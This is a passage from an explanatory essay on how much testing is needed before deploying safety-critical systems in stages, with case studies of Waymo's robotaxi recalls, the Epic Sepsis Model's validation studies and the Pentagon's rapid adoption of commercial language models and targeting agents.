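(1 − θ) × [(1 − q)ⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [θ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q)ⁿ].

Trying every value of q gives the worst case. The table compares this worst case with the result for a tester who has no prior knowledge, as in Littlewood and Strigini's model.

| Length of next stage | Chance of a death, starting with no idea | Chance of a death, starting 90% confident (worst case) |
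|---|---|---|
| A tenth of all driving so far | 9% | 0.4% |
| Equal to all driving so far | 50% | 2.6% |
| Ten times all driving so far | 91% | 7.3% |

Small steps are much safer than big ones, and the earlier evidence makes a large difference. The figures in the right-hand column are worthless, however, if the engineers had no good grounds for their 90%. UL 4600, a safety standard for driverless vehicles, therefore requires an assurance case, which would have to justify a figure like the 90%.

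The calculation also assumes that every trip carries the same risk. That is reasonable when a company puts more cars on the same streets. But when the company expands to freeways or a rainy city, its earlier trips provide little evidence about the risk there, and it should count trips in the new conditions from zero.

### Waymo's expansion and its safety record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, has used this method more extensively than any other American operator. In January 2023, it passed a million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to its *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023). By the end of June 2026, it had driven more than 270 million.

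Waymo began extending its service south from San Francisco in August 2024 and reached Mountain View in June 2025. That November, it became the first US company to offer driverless rides on freeways and said it would extend its service into San Jose over the next couple of weeks (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). The Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars in California, then approved a far larger area, including Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*). Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* also asked the state's utilities commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan for the larger operational design domain.

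Before the public rides in a new area, companies usually test with an employee at the wheel. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), companies with testing permits in the state covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, and they report when a safety driver takes control because of a fault or other concern. The mileage total doesn't show how many floods or closed lanes the cars encountered. Waymo also reviews each system's readiness before release. It describes its published crash figures as a check made afterwards, so they can't have justified the release itself.

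In the five metropolitan areas it analysed, Waymo reported 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The injury-crash figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. With 185 crashes, chance could shift the rate by roughly 14% either way, which cannot explain an 82% reduction.

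The evidence on deaths is weaker. Human drivers at the 2013 national rate would have killed about three people in 270 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. The software and the cities also changed over that distance, so the miles were not all driven by one product in one set of conditions.

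Outsiders can check part of this. The crash data come from reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, and Waymo (2025) publishes files that match its counts to those reports. Waymo makes the comparison with human drivers itself, but according to Quartz (2026), its research has passed peer review and includes work with the reinsurer Swiss Re. A newspaper's own analysis of the federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026).

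The comparison covers only part of what the cars now do. Waymo uses human crash rates for surface streets, so its figures do not show how its cars compare with people on freeways. The figures also show little about driving in snow, because none of the five areas (Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco) has snowy winters. Waymo plans to carry passengers in Detroit, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. By Bishop and Povyakalo's formula, 270 million miles with hardly any snow would support almost no claim about winter driving there. That evidence would have to come from winter tests, with their own count of snowy miles and failures.

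### School buses, a power cut and floods

Several of Waymo's problems since 2025 involved situations that make up a tiny share of its miles. One such situation is a school bus flashing its red lights, which American drivers must stop for. The Austin school district listed 19 times that Waymo cars illegally passed stopped buses, and said that at least five violations came after Waymo had told it the software was fixed. In some cases the car stopped but set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or folded away its stop sign, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

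IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* reports that Waymo cars stalled and caused gridlock in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco left traffic signals dark. A car can treat a dark signal as a stop sign, and a fleet might pass thousands of them one at a time without trouble. Testing single cars at single signals would not reveal what happens in a city-wide power cut, when many cars reach dark signals at the same time, among confused drivers and growing queues. If each car that cannot determine how to proceed calls a remote employee for help, hundreds may call at once.

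The power cut also shows why the independence condition matters. A hundred cars stuck in one power cut are closer to one failed trial than to a hundred, and a hundred cars that safely pass the same dark signal are likewise not a hundred separate successes. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes a way to include doubts about independence in the calculation, so that testers don't have to assume it.

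Heavy rain in San Antonio led to the next recall. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down, and drove in. The water swept it into Salado Creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WSOC-TV's *Recall alert* (2026). Another empty car had needed rescuing from high water in the city on 4 April. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software had detected the danger, but on roads with higher speed limits it might slow without stopping. The fault was in how the car responded to the danger, so a better detector of unfamiliar conditions would not have helped.

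Waymo owned all 3,791 recalled vehicles and could tighten their weather limits on the day of the accident, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. In effect, it shrank the operational design domain (ODD) while it looked for a repair. A month later, it paused service in Atlanta, Dallas and Houston because of flooding and severe weather (Tolomia, 2026, *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*).

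### Closed lanes on freeways

Waymo's engineers expected construction sites to be a problem on freeways. Before the freeway launch in November 2025, its software engineering director, Pierre Kreitmann, told reporters that construction and police activity could be different there and that crashes at freeway speeds would be more severe.

In April 2026, Waymo cars in the Phoenix area drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones six times, five of them on one day. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane, according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo stopped all freeway rides that week and later issued a recall. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars had either failed to recognize the construction zones or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

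Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June, according to the recall entry *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*. Between 1 October and 6 November, eight more cars entered closed lanes. Waymo restricted where its cars could drive on 6 November, but three more entered closed lanes on 9 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*.

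On 11 November, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The DMV also cited a car that had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles while they were slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other cities. On 19 November, it filed another recall over closed lanes and was still working on a fix (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

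Littlewood and Strigini thought that the only way to gain confidence in a repair was to run the software for a long time without seeing a failure. Suppose Waymo wanted to show that its cars would enter fewer than one closed lane in 10,000. By the rule of three, the cars would have to handle 30,000 closures without an error, and they are unlikely to meet that many in nine days on the road. Simulated closures could make up the number, but only if they resembled real ones closely enough. NHTSA is now also asking whether Waymo's remedy for school bus violations worked, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the remedy.

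Waymo pointed out that the November incidents involved no collisions or injuries, and no one reported an injury from the spring incidents. That makes 24 known entries into closed lanes or construction zones without a reported injury. Even if the entries were independent, the chance of injury could be as high as about 12% per entry by the rule of three. They were not independent, since seven happened in one area on one day, so the evidence is weaker than that. Waymo's injury statistics also wouldn't show the problem until a car hit someone.

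Another recall in November concerned a situation that lasted only a few seconds. In May, a Waymo car correctly stopped for a police officer directing traffic by hand. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from view, and once they had passed, the car drove on without permission and hit another vehicle. A test in which the officer stayed visible would not have revealed the fault. The company finished correcting the software on 6 November.

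### Who bears the risk of the early stages

A company that expands in stages learns about a new condition by exposing people to it, including road workers who, unlike passengers, did not choose to take part. State senator Dave Cortese, who represents much of the Santa Clara Valley, said of Waymo's expansion that "they're risking the ultimate tragedy". He also objected that state agencies make the decision and local officials have no power over it.

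In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car had braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6 and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are investigating. Even if Waymo is right about the speeds, a careful driver might have been going slower near a school before the child appeared.

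The strongest argument against waiting is that delay also leads to deaths. If Waymo's cars cause 82% fewer injury crashes, every trip that a human drives instead carries more risk. But an average can hide who is at risk. For example, fewer crashes among passengers in Phoenix would not necessarily make a road crew in Burlingame safer. Philip Koopman, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), argues that a lower overall failure rate will not make driverless cars acceptable if they shift risk from one group to another or drive in ways that would count as negligent in a person.

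The risk to the public depends mainly on how many miles the cars drive in each stage. Suppose that in some new condition a car is ten times as dangerous as the average American driver. In a stage of a million miles, the chance of a death would be about 10%. The mileage limit protects the public, but the company would probably see no deaths and learn nothing from their absence. It would learn more from injuries. At the reported national rate, average drivers would injure fewer than one person in a million miles, whereas this car would injure about eight. The company could notice the difference and stop, but several people would already have been hurt.

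A company could often stop a stage sooner by counting errors that hurt nobody, such as entering a closed lane. This protects people only if the company decides before the stage begins how many such errors will end it, and somebody outside the company can enforce that decision. Seven Waymo cars drove into a Bay Area construction site on one day in May, and California's ban came almost six months later.

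## A commercial sepsis alarm in hospitals it was not tested in

Unlike a driverless car that enters a closed lane, a hospital alarm that fails to warn about a patient makes no visible mistake. It can keep failing until someone compares its warnings with what happened to thousands of patients. Hundreds of American hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model before independent researchers published such a comparison in 2021.

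In sepsis, a severe reaction to an infection damages the organs. About a third of the patients who die in American hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague, and doctors often cannot tell who needs intensive care and who can go home with antibiotics.

### How the model works and how it spread

Epic Systems makes the electronic record software that more than half of American hospitals use. In 2018 it released a sepsis model that uses data from each patient's record, including age, other illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and medicines. The model multiplies each item by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. It repeats this every 15 or 20 minutes. The hospital chooses the score that sets off an alert, and Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8. Epic calculated the weights from 405,000 patient encounters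 in three health systems, which it did not name.

Hospitals got the model free with software they already had. By 2021, 170 of Epic's customers were using it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Epic also paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms, according to an investigation by the news site STAT, summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. Epic replied that the payments programme required a sepsis model but not necessarily its own, though a hospital that already had Epic's model free had little reason to look for another.

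Epic published its accuracy figures on a website for customers. Outsiders could not check them, and customers could not use them to predict how the model would perform on their own patients.

### The 2021 test at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Michigan was not one of the three health systems that supplied Epic's data. The hospital used a threshold of 6, which is within Epic's recommended range. The figures in the table are calculated from the study's counts.

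| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model detected 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It sent alerts on 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were right, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Patients without an alert were free of sepsis 95% of the time, compared with 93% of all patients.

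The model's AUROC, the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than one without, was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. The model was also poorly calibrated, meaning the risks it predicted did not match how often sepsis occurred.

Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the patients the model caught. It identified only 183 patients who had not received them in time, or one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

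Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. It said that doctors and nurses on a ward would need a higher one, and that each hospital had to tune the model before using it. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic also said the model would probably have found those 183 patients in real use. The company denied that the model was secret, saying that customers could see the full formula.

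The point about the 183 patients is fair, since some hospitals might accept 38 alerts to find one of them. But a higher threshold would have caught even fewer than a third of the cases, and it could not have changed the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds. A hospital also can't learn how well the formula works just by seeing it, because someone still has to run it on the hospital's patients and count the mistakes.

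### Why the model did worse than its maker reported

One possible explanation is that Epic and the researchers defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis and counted it as starting when a doctor intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that hospitals bill differently and doctors miss some cases, so the model had learned to predict the sepsis that doctors recognised. He added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

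In a later study of Epic's revised model, measured performance varied with the definition of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, compared the model's scores for the same patients with three standard definitions. The definition behind Medicare's quality measure gave 2,366 cases and an AUROC of 0.94. Sepsis-3, the definition researchers mostly use, gave 5,832 cases and an AUROC of 0.89, and the public health surveillance definition gave 3,881 cases and an AUROC of 0.85.

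In a study of nine hospitals, the original model also did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Very sick patients often have abnormal readings whether or not they have sepsis. Dutta and colleagues saw the same pattern within one health system, where the revised model's AUROC for sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

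The most damaging explanation is that the model's scores partly reflected doctors' suspicions. Its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors order when they already suspect an infection. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, 2024) tested this on 77,582 stays at Michigan by changing which scores they counted. The last row of the table leaves out every score after a doctor first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which may mean the doctor suspects sepsis.

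| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

About 5% of all the patients had sepsis, so the alerts in the last row did no better than picking patients at random. The timing matters because in 85% of sepsis cases, treatment or testing began before the patient met the criteria.

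Part of this fall occurs because the record contains less data early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders and used only vital signs, nurses' scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUROC of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Lack of data may therefore account for more than half of the drop in Epic's model, and its reliance on doctors' orders for much of the rest.

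The 0.87 for whole stays is higher than anything Epic had claimed, and it came from Michigan's own patients, so its patients can't fully explain the low score in 2021. A hospital that tested the model on its own records but made the mistake of counting scores from the whole stay would have concluded that the model worked well there, so testing on local data is not enough by itself.

### What happened when the pandemic began

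The Michigan data in the 2021 study ended in October 2019, a few months before COVID-19 changed the mix of patients in hospitals. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts in four health systems before and after each one's first COVID-19 case. Three weeks after that case, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients than three weeks before it, because they had cancelled planned operations. But alerts had risen by 43%, from 953 a day to 1,363, and the share of patients with an alert on a given day had risen from 9% to 21%.

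The researchers did not measure accuracy, and the increase in alerts may have been warranted, since the remaining patients were sicker. Even accurate alerts could have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response around bacterial infections. Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. A running count of alerts, like the drift tests described earlier, could have revealed the same problem without relying on overworked nurses to report it.

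### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using one set of weights, and it uses the Sepsis-3 definition. Each health system can retrain it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems that had retrained it. For each system, they found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

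| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one in all four hospital systems. Its AUROC was still at least 0.80 when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But the right threshold varied so much between hospital systems that if Michigan had used Emory's, it would have caught far fewer cases than it expected.

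Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis during that hour. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. Catching 60% of the rest means catching only about 42% of all cases.

Live alerts may also have inflated the results. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and those orders are among the criteria used to identify sepsis under Sepsis-3. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small.

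By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

Epic's best answer to its critics would be evidence that fewer patients die. It told Becker's that sepsis deaths had fallen by 22% at Prisma Health and by 7% at Yale after they adopted its model. Dutta and colleagues knew of only one study that showed a possible improvement in outcomes with Epic's model, and it compared death rates before and after the alerts began. They warned that such a comparison can mislead if staff start to notice milder cases. Suppose 20 of 100 sepsis patients die. If an alarm leads staff to diagnose another 50 mild cases, all of whom would have survived anyway, the death rate falls from 20% to 13% even though the same number of patients die.

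### Testing the alarm in silence

Many researchers now recommend that each hospital test such a model on its own patients before use and again at intervals. The cleanest first test is a silent trial, in which the model runs on current patients but nobody sees its scores. This prevents the alerts from influencing doctors and thereby altering the outcomes that the hospital uses to judge the model.

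Dutta and colleagues tested Epic's revised sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, which has nine hospitals around Boston and elsewhere in the north-east. They first trained the model on about 250,000 of the hospital system's own encounters from 2023. From March to August 2024, it scored every adult patient every 15 minutes and stored the scores without displaying them. The researchers then compared the scores with what had happened in 198,494 encounters.

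At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82% of cases, typically 3.4 hours before the patient met the definition of sepsis. It also flagged 21% of all encounters, or roughly 250 patients a day across the nine hospitals, of whom about 29 (one in nine) would have had sepsis. Before anyone received an alert, managers could use such figures to decide whether they had enough nurses.

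The researchers also looked for signs that the model was relying on doctors' suspicions. Its accuracy under Sepsis-3 did not fall when they excluded scores generated after the first order for a blood culture or antibiotics. This is weak reassurance, because Sepsis-3 already dates the start of sepsis from the culture or the antibiotics. When they instead excluded scores generated after the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

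A silent trial cannot show whether alerts help patients. To find out, a hospital would have to give alerts for some patients and not others, and compare the two groups' outcomes.

### How many patients a test needs

The number of sepsis cases matters more than the number of patients. If a model catches a share s of cases, and a hospital wants to know s to within a margin d with 95% confidence, it needs about

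1.96² × s(1 − s) / d²

cases. To measure a sensitivity of 60% to within five percentage points, it needs about 370. If 3% of patients have sepsis, that means about 12,300 patients. A margin of ten points would need only about 3,100 patients, but the hospital could not then tell a model that catches half of all cases from one that catches 70%.

Mass General Brigham had 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3, far more than enough, but its two smallest hospitals had 102 between them in five and a half months. A hospital of that size working alone would need more than three years to collect 370 cases. Estimates from very few cases can be badly misleading. For women admitted through the maternity unit, the AUROC under the surveillance definition was 0.04, with a reported margin of 0.01 either way, but it was based on a single case of sepsis.

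Small hospitals also get more false alarms for each real one. Only 0.9% of patients at those two hospitals had sepsis. If the alarm at that threshold caught the same share of sepsis cases there as in the whole system, and wrongly flagged the same share of other patients, about one alert in 27 would be correct.

A small hospital can pool its patients with those of similar hospitals to test the alarm, or rely on a test done at a similar hospital. In either case, it can then check a modest number of its own cases for gross errors. It could also decline to use the alarm. Pooling works less well with the revised model if each hospital trains its own copy, because the copies are then different products. A shared copy would avoid this problem but might suit each hospital less well.

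### Repeating the test, and paying for it

Testing once before use would not have prepared Michigan for the pandemic. A hospital can easily count alerts every week, and should repeat the full test when the model, the record software or the mix of patients changes. Mass General Brigham calculated accuracy week by week during its trial and found no drift. Accuracy is harder to measure once the alerts are live and affect what doctors do. Wong, Currey and colleagues had wanted to run both versions silently side by side, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts. A hospital could still withhold alerts for a small random group of patients, if an ethics board agreed.

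Hospitals bear most of the cost. Epic's model was free, but some hospitals told STAT that they had needed at least a year to refine it before they saw any benefit. An editorial published with the 2021 study argued that health systems should employ data scientists for this work, just as they already pay clinicians to adapt national guidelines to local patients. Few small hospitals could do so. Cisco, the National Science Foundation and a University of Michigan programme funded Kamran and colleagues, whose research provided some of the best evidence about the original model. Other buyers benefited, but they could not have counted on anyone doing that research.

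### What regulators and accreditors ask for

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates companies that make medical devices. Its September 2022 guidance treats software as a device if it analyses a patient's data to detect a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts staff. By then, hundreds of hospitals had been using Epic's model for years. The guidance sets out the agency's view and is not itself binding. In 2024 the FDA authorised a sepsis tool from another company, Prenosis. In January 2026 it relaxed its approach to some other kinds of decision software.

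The Department of Health and Human Services has separate rules for companies that sell certified health record software, including Epic. From January 2025, these companies had to show customers certain facts about each predictive tool they supplied, such as its purpose, its training data and any outside validation. The rule did not require them to do that validation. In December 2025, the department proposed dropping the disclosure requirement as part of a wider effort to reduce regulation.

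The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued voluntary guidance on AI in September 2025 with an industry group, the Coalition for Health AI. The guidance encourages hospitals to check how a tool was validated, test it locally where they can, and monitor it afterwards.

None of these measures requires a hospital to find out how accurate a sepsis alarm is on its own patients before using it. But the federal government judges hospitals on how they handle sepsis, which gives them a reason to install one.

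## Commercial language models and agents in military use

Epic's sepsis model has one task, so a hospital can count how often it is right. The US military is buying commercial language models that will attempt almost any task, from summarising reports to proposing targets. The main disagreement is over how much testing each task needs and whether the military can wait for it.

### What the Pentagon has bought

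In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon also offers models such as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to all its personnel through a service called GenAI.mil, according to the CDAO. That is about three million people, many of whom presumably use the models for office work, where a mistake usually only wastes time.

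On 1 May 2026, the department announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (DefenseScoop, 2026). The approval covers Impact Level 6, the networks that handle secret data, and the semi-official Impact Level 7, though some companies were still finalising their contracts (Breaking Defense, 2026). Impact Levels describe how sensitive the data on a network are, so approval to handle those data is not evidence that a system's answers are right.

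The most ambitious project is Agent Network, which the department launched on 25 June 2026. An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as databases and messaging systems. Agent Network's agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders targeting options "within seconds", according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026). The CDAO leads the project with the Pacific, Southern and European commands, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. (The Trump administration renamed the Department of Defense the Department of War.)

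Officials say that Agent Network does not select targets autonomously, and MeriTalk describes its agents as human-supervised. But the department's January strategy memo gave the project's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it and checking the result. The two descriptions are compatible if a person makes every decision to attack, though the agents would still influence which targets that person sees.

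### The rules on testing

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for rigorous verification and realistic operational tests, as quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*. Because the directive covers weapon systems, software that only suggests targets to an officer may fall outside it, even if the officer accepts nearly every suggestion. In February 2025 the department also published a guidebook on testing AI, but programmes can decline to follow its advice.

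In a strategy memo of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) ordered the CDAO to get the latest models to users within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for future purchases. The memo lists testing and certification among the areas where staff must eliminate "blockers". A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law.

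The department will judge AI projects by how fast they deploy, how much people use them and how they affect missions. It will base funding mainly on use and mission effect. The memo does not require projects to report error rates, so a popular tool that is often wrong might keep its funding for some time.

Thirty days is a short time to test a new model, but it can be enough for some tasks. By the rule of three, testers who want to show that a model makes a dangerous mistake in fewer than 1 case in 1,000 need 3,000 independent cases without one. That is 100 cases a day for each task, and somebody has to know the right answer to every case. A unit that translates documents could prepare a test set in advance and run each new model on it within hours, but a unit that plans campaigns has no such set, because a campaign plan seldom has one right answer.

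Congress had already asked for a slower, more formal process. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), part of the annual defence act that became law on 18 December 2025, sets four deadlines.

| Deadline | What the department must do |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up a team to design a standard assessment of AI models |
| 1 January 2027 | Choose organisations to lead on each area of AI use |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the assessment framework |
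| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing all major AI systems |

The framework must include performance standards and test procedures, and the team must match the level of assessment to the risk of each use. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive these requirements, because they are law. But the section does not require the department to assess a system before using it. A model that went onto a classified network in May 2026 could be in use for 20 months before the last deadline, or the department might have replaced it several times by then.

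Two details weaken the section further. A system counts as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a targeting tool with 200 users would not require the assessment. The head of the CDAO leads the team that designs the assessment, and the CDAO also runs Agent Network and reports monthly on how fast it is deploying AI.

The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* covers publicly available models on classified computers in the intelligence agencies. The agencies' chief AI officer must set testing standards in proportion to risk, as well as standards for secure computers on which agencies can test a model before buying it. The section gives no deadline. Because the section covers only intelligence agencies, one of them and a combat command could use the same model on similar data under different testing rules.

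### The department's case for speed

The department's position in the January memo is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a model does what people intend. There is a good argument for this position. Soldiers still make decisions while they wait for a tool, and tired staff officers miss things too. Newer models handle many kinds of unfamiliar input better, so an old model that passed its tests could be more dangerous than a new one that has not yet been tested. Some faults appear only in the field, and the department wants operators' feedback "within days not years".

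The Patriot's failure at Dhahran supports this argument, because the corrected software arrived a day too late. But auditors could check that correction by calculation, whereas a new language model may fix some of the old model's errors and introduce others that nobody can predict.

Feedback from operators also works only for mistakes they can see. An officer will soon notice if a model gets the name of a unit wrong. If the model misreads an intercepted conversation, the officer may never find out, just as nurses could not see which patients the sepsis alarm had missed. It can take months to establish who was in a building hit by an air strike.

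The department's claim is probably true of some tasks and false of others. A month's delay in summarising maintenance records may well do more harm than a few errors would, but a single error by a tool that proposes targets can kill a family. The memo compares the two risks for the whole department at once and estimates neither. A command could estimate both for its own work by running the old and new models on the same recent cases and counting each one's serious mistakes.

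### Khlaaf's criticism of the contracts

The AI Now Institute quoted its chief AI scientist, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf, as saying that the models covered by the July 2025 contracts had "clearly not been appropriately assessed". She pointed out that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than the department took to award the contracts. The department had also recently halved the staff of the office that oversees operational testing. She judged from public results that the four companies' models would probably fall short of the usual standards for critical military systems. She accepted that purely experimental contracts might not need such tests, but the department had said these models would address critical national security challenges.

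Some of her evidence is indirect. A contract can come long before anyone relies on the product, and the department may have run unpublished tests. But under the nuclear industry's rule, the buyer has to produce the evidence, so a critic does not have to prove that it is missing.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that a model's score on puzzles or general knowledge provides no failure rate for identifying targets. They compare this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and no test approves vehicles in general. They also want democratic institutions to decide how much risk is acceptable before engineers test whether a system meets that limit. Without that decision, testers can measure an error rate but cannot say whether it is low enough.

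In Gaza, Israeli forces used commercial models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations, although such models are known to be less accurate in Arabic. Mistranslations can then enter other software that recommends targets. Another Israeli program used mobile phone signals to estimate how many civilians were in an area, but it did not account for phones that were switched off or children without phones. A test that compared the estimate with the number of phones would have missed this error, because the program was meant to estimate the number of people.

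Khlaaf and Myers West go too far when they write that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data. The best recent models have solved mathematics problems disguised in ways that were probably absent from their training data. They also go too far in rejecting comparisons with human performance on the grounds that AI fails in different and less predictable ways. A commander choosing between a model and a tired analyst still needs to know which makes more mistakes. The comparison should also record the kinds of mistakes each makes, because an average would hide errors that no analyst would commit.

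Khlaaf's point about control is harder to dismiss. In July 2025, xAI's Grok praised Hitler after the company changed its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. xAI had changed how Grok behaved without releasing a new model. A military buyer could reduce this risk by running a fixed copy of the model on its own computers, but only if the system prompt were fixed too.

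### Accrediting a model use by use

In The Cipher Brief, a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, has proposed a position between the department's and Khlaaf's. The department would accredit each model for specific uses instead of declaring it safe for government in general. Testers would score the model statistically under the conditions of a particular mission. A general model might manage the workflow, but specialised agents or ordinary programs, each tested for its function, would carry out the tasks.

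Suppose an army wants a model to translate captured documents. It could test the model on 2,000 documents in the local dialect, some of them handwritten or torn. If the model rarely missed an important document but often confused people's names, the army could accredit it to sort documents for human translators but not to identify people to attack. An officer who later used it to identify targets would be breaking a rule, whereas a blanket approval would allow that use.

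Three million people will think of more uses than any office can test. The department would therefore need a simple rule for deciding which uses require accreditation, such as requiring it for any use that could affect whom its forces attack. Section 1533 partly meets this need by requiring the assessment team to create a process for reviewing and approving uses.

A weakness in the proposal is that it lets an untested general model manage the work. If that model decides which images go to an accredited vehicle detector, it can fail to send an image that shows a vehicle, and the system will then miss that vehicle however accurate the detector is.

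### Anthropic's limits on its product

The classified-network agreements of May 2026 followed a contract dispute between the department and Anthropic over ethical limits on AI in warfare and surveillance, according to DefenseScoop. Anthropic had won one of the four contracts in 2025 but was not on the new list. It had refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to BeInCrypto's *US Department of War Signs AI Agreements With 7 Top Tech Companies*.

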